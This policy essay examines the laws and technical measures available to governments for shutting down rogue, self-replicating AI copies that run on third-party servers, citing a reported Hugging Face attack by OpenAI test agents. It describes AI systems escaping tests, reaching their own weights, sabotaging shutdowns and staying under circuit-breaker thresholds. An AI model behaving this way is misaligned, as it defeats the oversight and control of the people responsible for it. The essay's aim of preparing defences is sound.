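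AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider, the company that puts a model on the market, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 generally have another year to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

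Recalling an AI system under EU law means getting it back from customers or disabling their use of it. A company can do that for a model running on its own machines but not for a copy that has escaped, and Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission no power over the company hosting that copy. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or development before release, so the recall power might not cover a model that escaped from a test.

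The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's formal powers as a sequence that starts with a request for documents. Article 93 of the Act allows a "structured dialogue" before the Commission asks for a recall but doesn't require one, so the Commission could skip that dialogue in an emergency.

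Congress added a provision on wire communications to Section 706 of the US Communications Act in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It allows the government to close any facility for wire communication once the president has proclaimed a state or threat of war. This could disconnect a data center regardless of who its customers were, so it might affect copies that no developer controls. But an outbreak of rogue copies might not count as a threat of war, and lawyers disagree about how far the section applies to the internet. Colgan and colleagues consider the existing powers to force a disconnection ill-suited, untested or both. They also point out that officials would have to block every network path into the building, which would involve many private companies.

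Cutting the electricity would be no easier. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They also cite two recent cases in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side. Microsoft obtained one in February 2010 to cut off 277 web domains that controlled a botnet called Waledac. A similar order might stop a copy at a known address within a day or two, if the host obeyed.

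Governments can also use laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). These restrictions worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of leading models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They have only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's files or a loss of control over the model counts only if it has killed or injured somebody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A copy that was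 quietly earning money in another company's data center might therefore go unreported. Even if the developer did report it, SB 53 wouldn't let the state order anyone to switch the copy off.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could limit such state rules. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed keeping state rules that give more protection.

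An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of training and of copies they controlled. That limit made sense for companies that release models freely, because they can't switch off downloaded copies. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's AI work if it used enough computing power to train a covered model. A small rogue copy would have used far less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

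### The American kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow down or shut down a system. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, but it was still in a House committee in late November.

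The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, would cover a system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could issue an order after a system's unintended behavior killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. It could also act before anyone was harmed, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown or gained unauthorized access to its own weights. The trigger for access to weights is especially useful because a system needs its weights before it can copy itself elsewhere.

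A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, equivalent to $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from the system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. But the government could also take the company to court, and few companies would want to be seen defying an emergency order.

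When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. If a hospital could switch to last year's model within minutes, shutting down this year's model would harm it much less.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers, but the bill would still cover the model only if OpenAI offered it to others.

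The department's orders would also go only to the AI company. If copies were running on rented machines in Ohio, the department could order the company to shut the system down, and the company could truthfully reply that it had switched off every copy it controlled. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for copies that can replicate within an hour.

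### Britain's rejected last-resort power

Alex Sobel, a British Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI helped him draft it. As worded in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the clause would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems in it, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The power would have applied regardless of who developed the AI or rented the machine. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it as intended for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security.

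Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, and the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, relaying the BBC).

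This is a good argument against banning a foreign company's model. It is weaker against a power to switch off copies running in British data centers, since that would at least remove those copies and might stop any attacks they were making on British hospitals. Every country with a small share of the world's AI hardware could make the same argument. If they all did, the copies could keep running in dozens of countries whose governments did not object to a recall but thought joining it was pointless.

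In October the government proposed a different clause that would allow officials to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wanted to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The clause might help investigators understand an escaped model, but inspecting a company doesn't stop a copy. The bill was still before Parliament on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI law.

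The UK's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm to people, and Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days. Ministers could probably use such regulations to close a data center. But the government didn't use this power even in the pandemic, and officials might hesitate to rely on it for the first time while copies were spreading.

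### Plans for the first hours

Legal authority is of little use if nobody warns the person who holds it. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, let their hacking test continue after the alert in June. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025) covers how to detect an incident, warn people who can act, and contain the system. Gruetzemacher says it emphasizes organizational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved.

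RAND's definition of loss of control is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It covers any case where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and this failure leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly. A plan based on this definition would therefore take effect while one host could still end the incident, but it would also produce more false alarms.

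Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), the source of the scale from "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, combines emergency planning with limits on what AI systems can do. It recommends controlling where a system is used, what tools it has and what it may do without approval. An agent that books hospital appointments, for example, doesn't need to rent servers or create login credentials. If it never had those abilities, investigators would have fewer places to search after something went wrong. The limits would not stop a copy already running without restrictions on a stranger's machine.

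### Automatic breakers and authorized steps

Gruetzemacher argues that planners need two kinds of response. One kind, *circuit breakers*, automatically cuts a connection or pauses a system when a measurement crosses a set limit, and people can quickly reset it. For example, US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Power grids and nuclear reactors have similar protections.

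*Escalation* requires people to authorize each step, and more drastic measures need more senior approval. Each measure stays in place until somebody confirms that the threat is gone.

He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow. Breaking the connection usually ends such accidents. He recommends escalation against a system that deliberately resists, because it will adapt to whatever the responders do and may wait for the restrictions to end.

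Circuit breakers are also easier to introduce than plans for escalation. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could adopt them now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing to escalate is politically hard and requires high-level decisions about national security. But copies that spread deliberately would mostly have to be dealt with through escalation. A capable copy could also learn the limit that trips a breaker and stay just below it.

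Automatic breakers could still help in the first hour, before anyone knows whether the cause is an accident. If a data center's breaker cut off a machine that had started scanning thousands of others for weaknesses, it might stop a copy before it replicates. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to fail safe, disconnecting the system if they are damaged. That protects against a copy that tries to disable the breaker, but also gives an attacker an easy way to cause an outage.

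Misfires could be very expensive. If each of the 5,427 data centers in the United States had a breaker that wrongly shut down the whole building once every ten years, there would be about 540 false shutdowns a year. At an illustrative $100 million each, they would cost $54 billion a year. A breaker that only paused one customer's AI work for half an hour could misfire just as often without doing much harm. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as a widespread power cut. He allows a possible exception, with a very high threshold, for cases where an AI has already left people unable to give the order.

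Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to controls at the level of a data center, such as kill switches for its AI chips. They judge that there is still no working prototype of controls built into the chips themselves, or of models that can run only on particular hardware. Restricting models to particular hardware would be the most direct protection against a copy on a stranger's machine.

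### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the country to get through it. He wants governments to stockpile food and medicine and prepare backup power, so that the harm from even a drastic shutdown would be manageable. A shutdown would then also be worthwhile at a lower probability of catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher also expects this preparation to deter an AI considering a takeover. If people could survive without their networks for a month, their threat to shut the networks down would be more believable. This is speculative because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances much as a hostile government would. He acknowledges that an AI that expected to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

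Iran's blackouts give the main argument some support, because the country's national network made them easier to sustain. But the RAND players already accepted disruption and mainly lacked information. For leaders like them, a list of data centers and a rehearsed shutdown order might help more than stockpiled food.

Preparation on this scale would be expensive, and voters rarely reward it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to prepare that might appeal to leaders who doubt that rogue copies are a serious danger. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common, and argues that countries that recover well will keep more of AI's benefits and could even overtake a country that developed advanced AI first. The same backup systems would help in a cloud outage or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no rogue copy ever appeared.

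Governments have a mixed record of preparing for rare disasters. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both did badly when Covid-19 arrived a few months later, and Britain's public inquiry found that the country had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic. South Korea changed its laws on testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. It approved a Covid-19 test in early February 2020 and never imposed a national lockdown.

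South Korea had learned from a real outbreak that killed 38 people. Governments could learn a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, which did much less harm, but some may not. In February 2026, British ministers were still treating the challenges of AI as a "chronic" risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British government uses that term for long-term problems and has a separate category for sudden emergencies.

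### Paying hosts and agreeing on triggers

A government could remove a host's main reason to wait by promising to cover its losses. In the earlier example of 20 hosting companies, a government could spend $100 million to compensate all of them in full and prevent $400 million of damage. Section 706 already provides for "just compensation" when the government takes over a communications facility, although an owner who is only ordered to close one might not qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act has no provision for compensation.

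Hosts might take fewer precautions if they knew the government would compensate them. American policy on bird flu suggests a way to reduce this risk. The Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it orders destroyed, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early gets more money. Large farms must also have an approved plan for keeping infections out. Governments could similarly pay hosts only if they had checked their customers' identities and disconnected a reported machine within an hour.

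The promise would have to come before the incident. A host that expects to spend two years arguing over its claim will hesitate.

Triggers agreed beforehand could also save time. A government might decide in advance that one confirmed copy on an outside machine is enough for the host to disconnect that machine, and that copies at 50 hosts are enough to switch off AI hardware across a region. The first step would not need a minister's approval. Ministers could still decide against the second, but they would have to explain why they were ignoring their own rule, whereas at present they would have to explain why they had shut anything down.

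### Abuse of shutdown powers

The powers that would help a government stop rogue copies could also help it silence people. Iran's blackouts suggest that Gruetzemacher's argument about resilience may apply just as well to leaders with bad motives.

The American bill has a milder version of this problem. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the department identified as a risk, including a risk of violating the company's own terms of service. After declaring an incident, the department could order such suspensions if they were proportionate. It would have to consult other agencies and report to Congress, and a company could challenge an order in court. But the order would stay in force during the department's own review, and ordinary users would have no right of appeal under the bill.

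The British government's October clause drew similar criticism. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it gave ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament would have only about one day to examine it. She also worried that regulation would delay Britain's access to the best foreign models.

A carefully drafted law could reduce the danger by letting officials disconnect particular machines for up to three days, requiring a judge's approval for any longer, and forbidding use of the power against lawful speech. These limits would hardly hinder a recall, because stopping a copy on a known server rarely takes three days. They would be harder to apply to a long regional shutdown. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems have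 spread would require far more intrusive measures.

### The accords of 2026

A national plan doesn't bind a state that won't cooperate. Gruetzemacher calls the lack of international coordination one of the main limitations of his framework. He suggests that governments negotiate protocols beforehand for shutting down systems in several countries at once.

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 were much more modest. On September 29 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. Better internal controls might stop a copy from escaping or help a company notice an escape sooner, but they wouldn't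 give the company any authority over a machine in somebody else's data center.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is more relevant to a recall because the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Such an alert might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations sooner. But The Next Web reported that the Paris Call sets no deadline for these alerts. Neither the United States nor China signed it, and neither did Google or Meta, which own a large part of the world's AI hardware. An official with a list of infected addresses would still have to contact many of the most important hosts separately.
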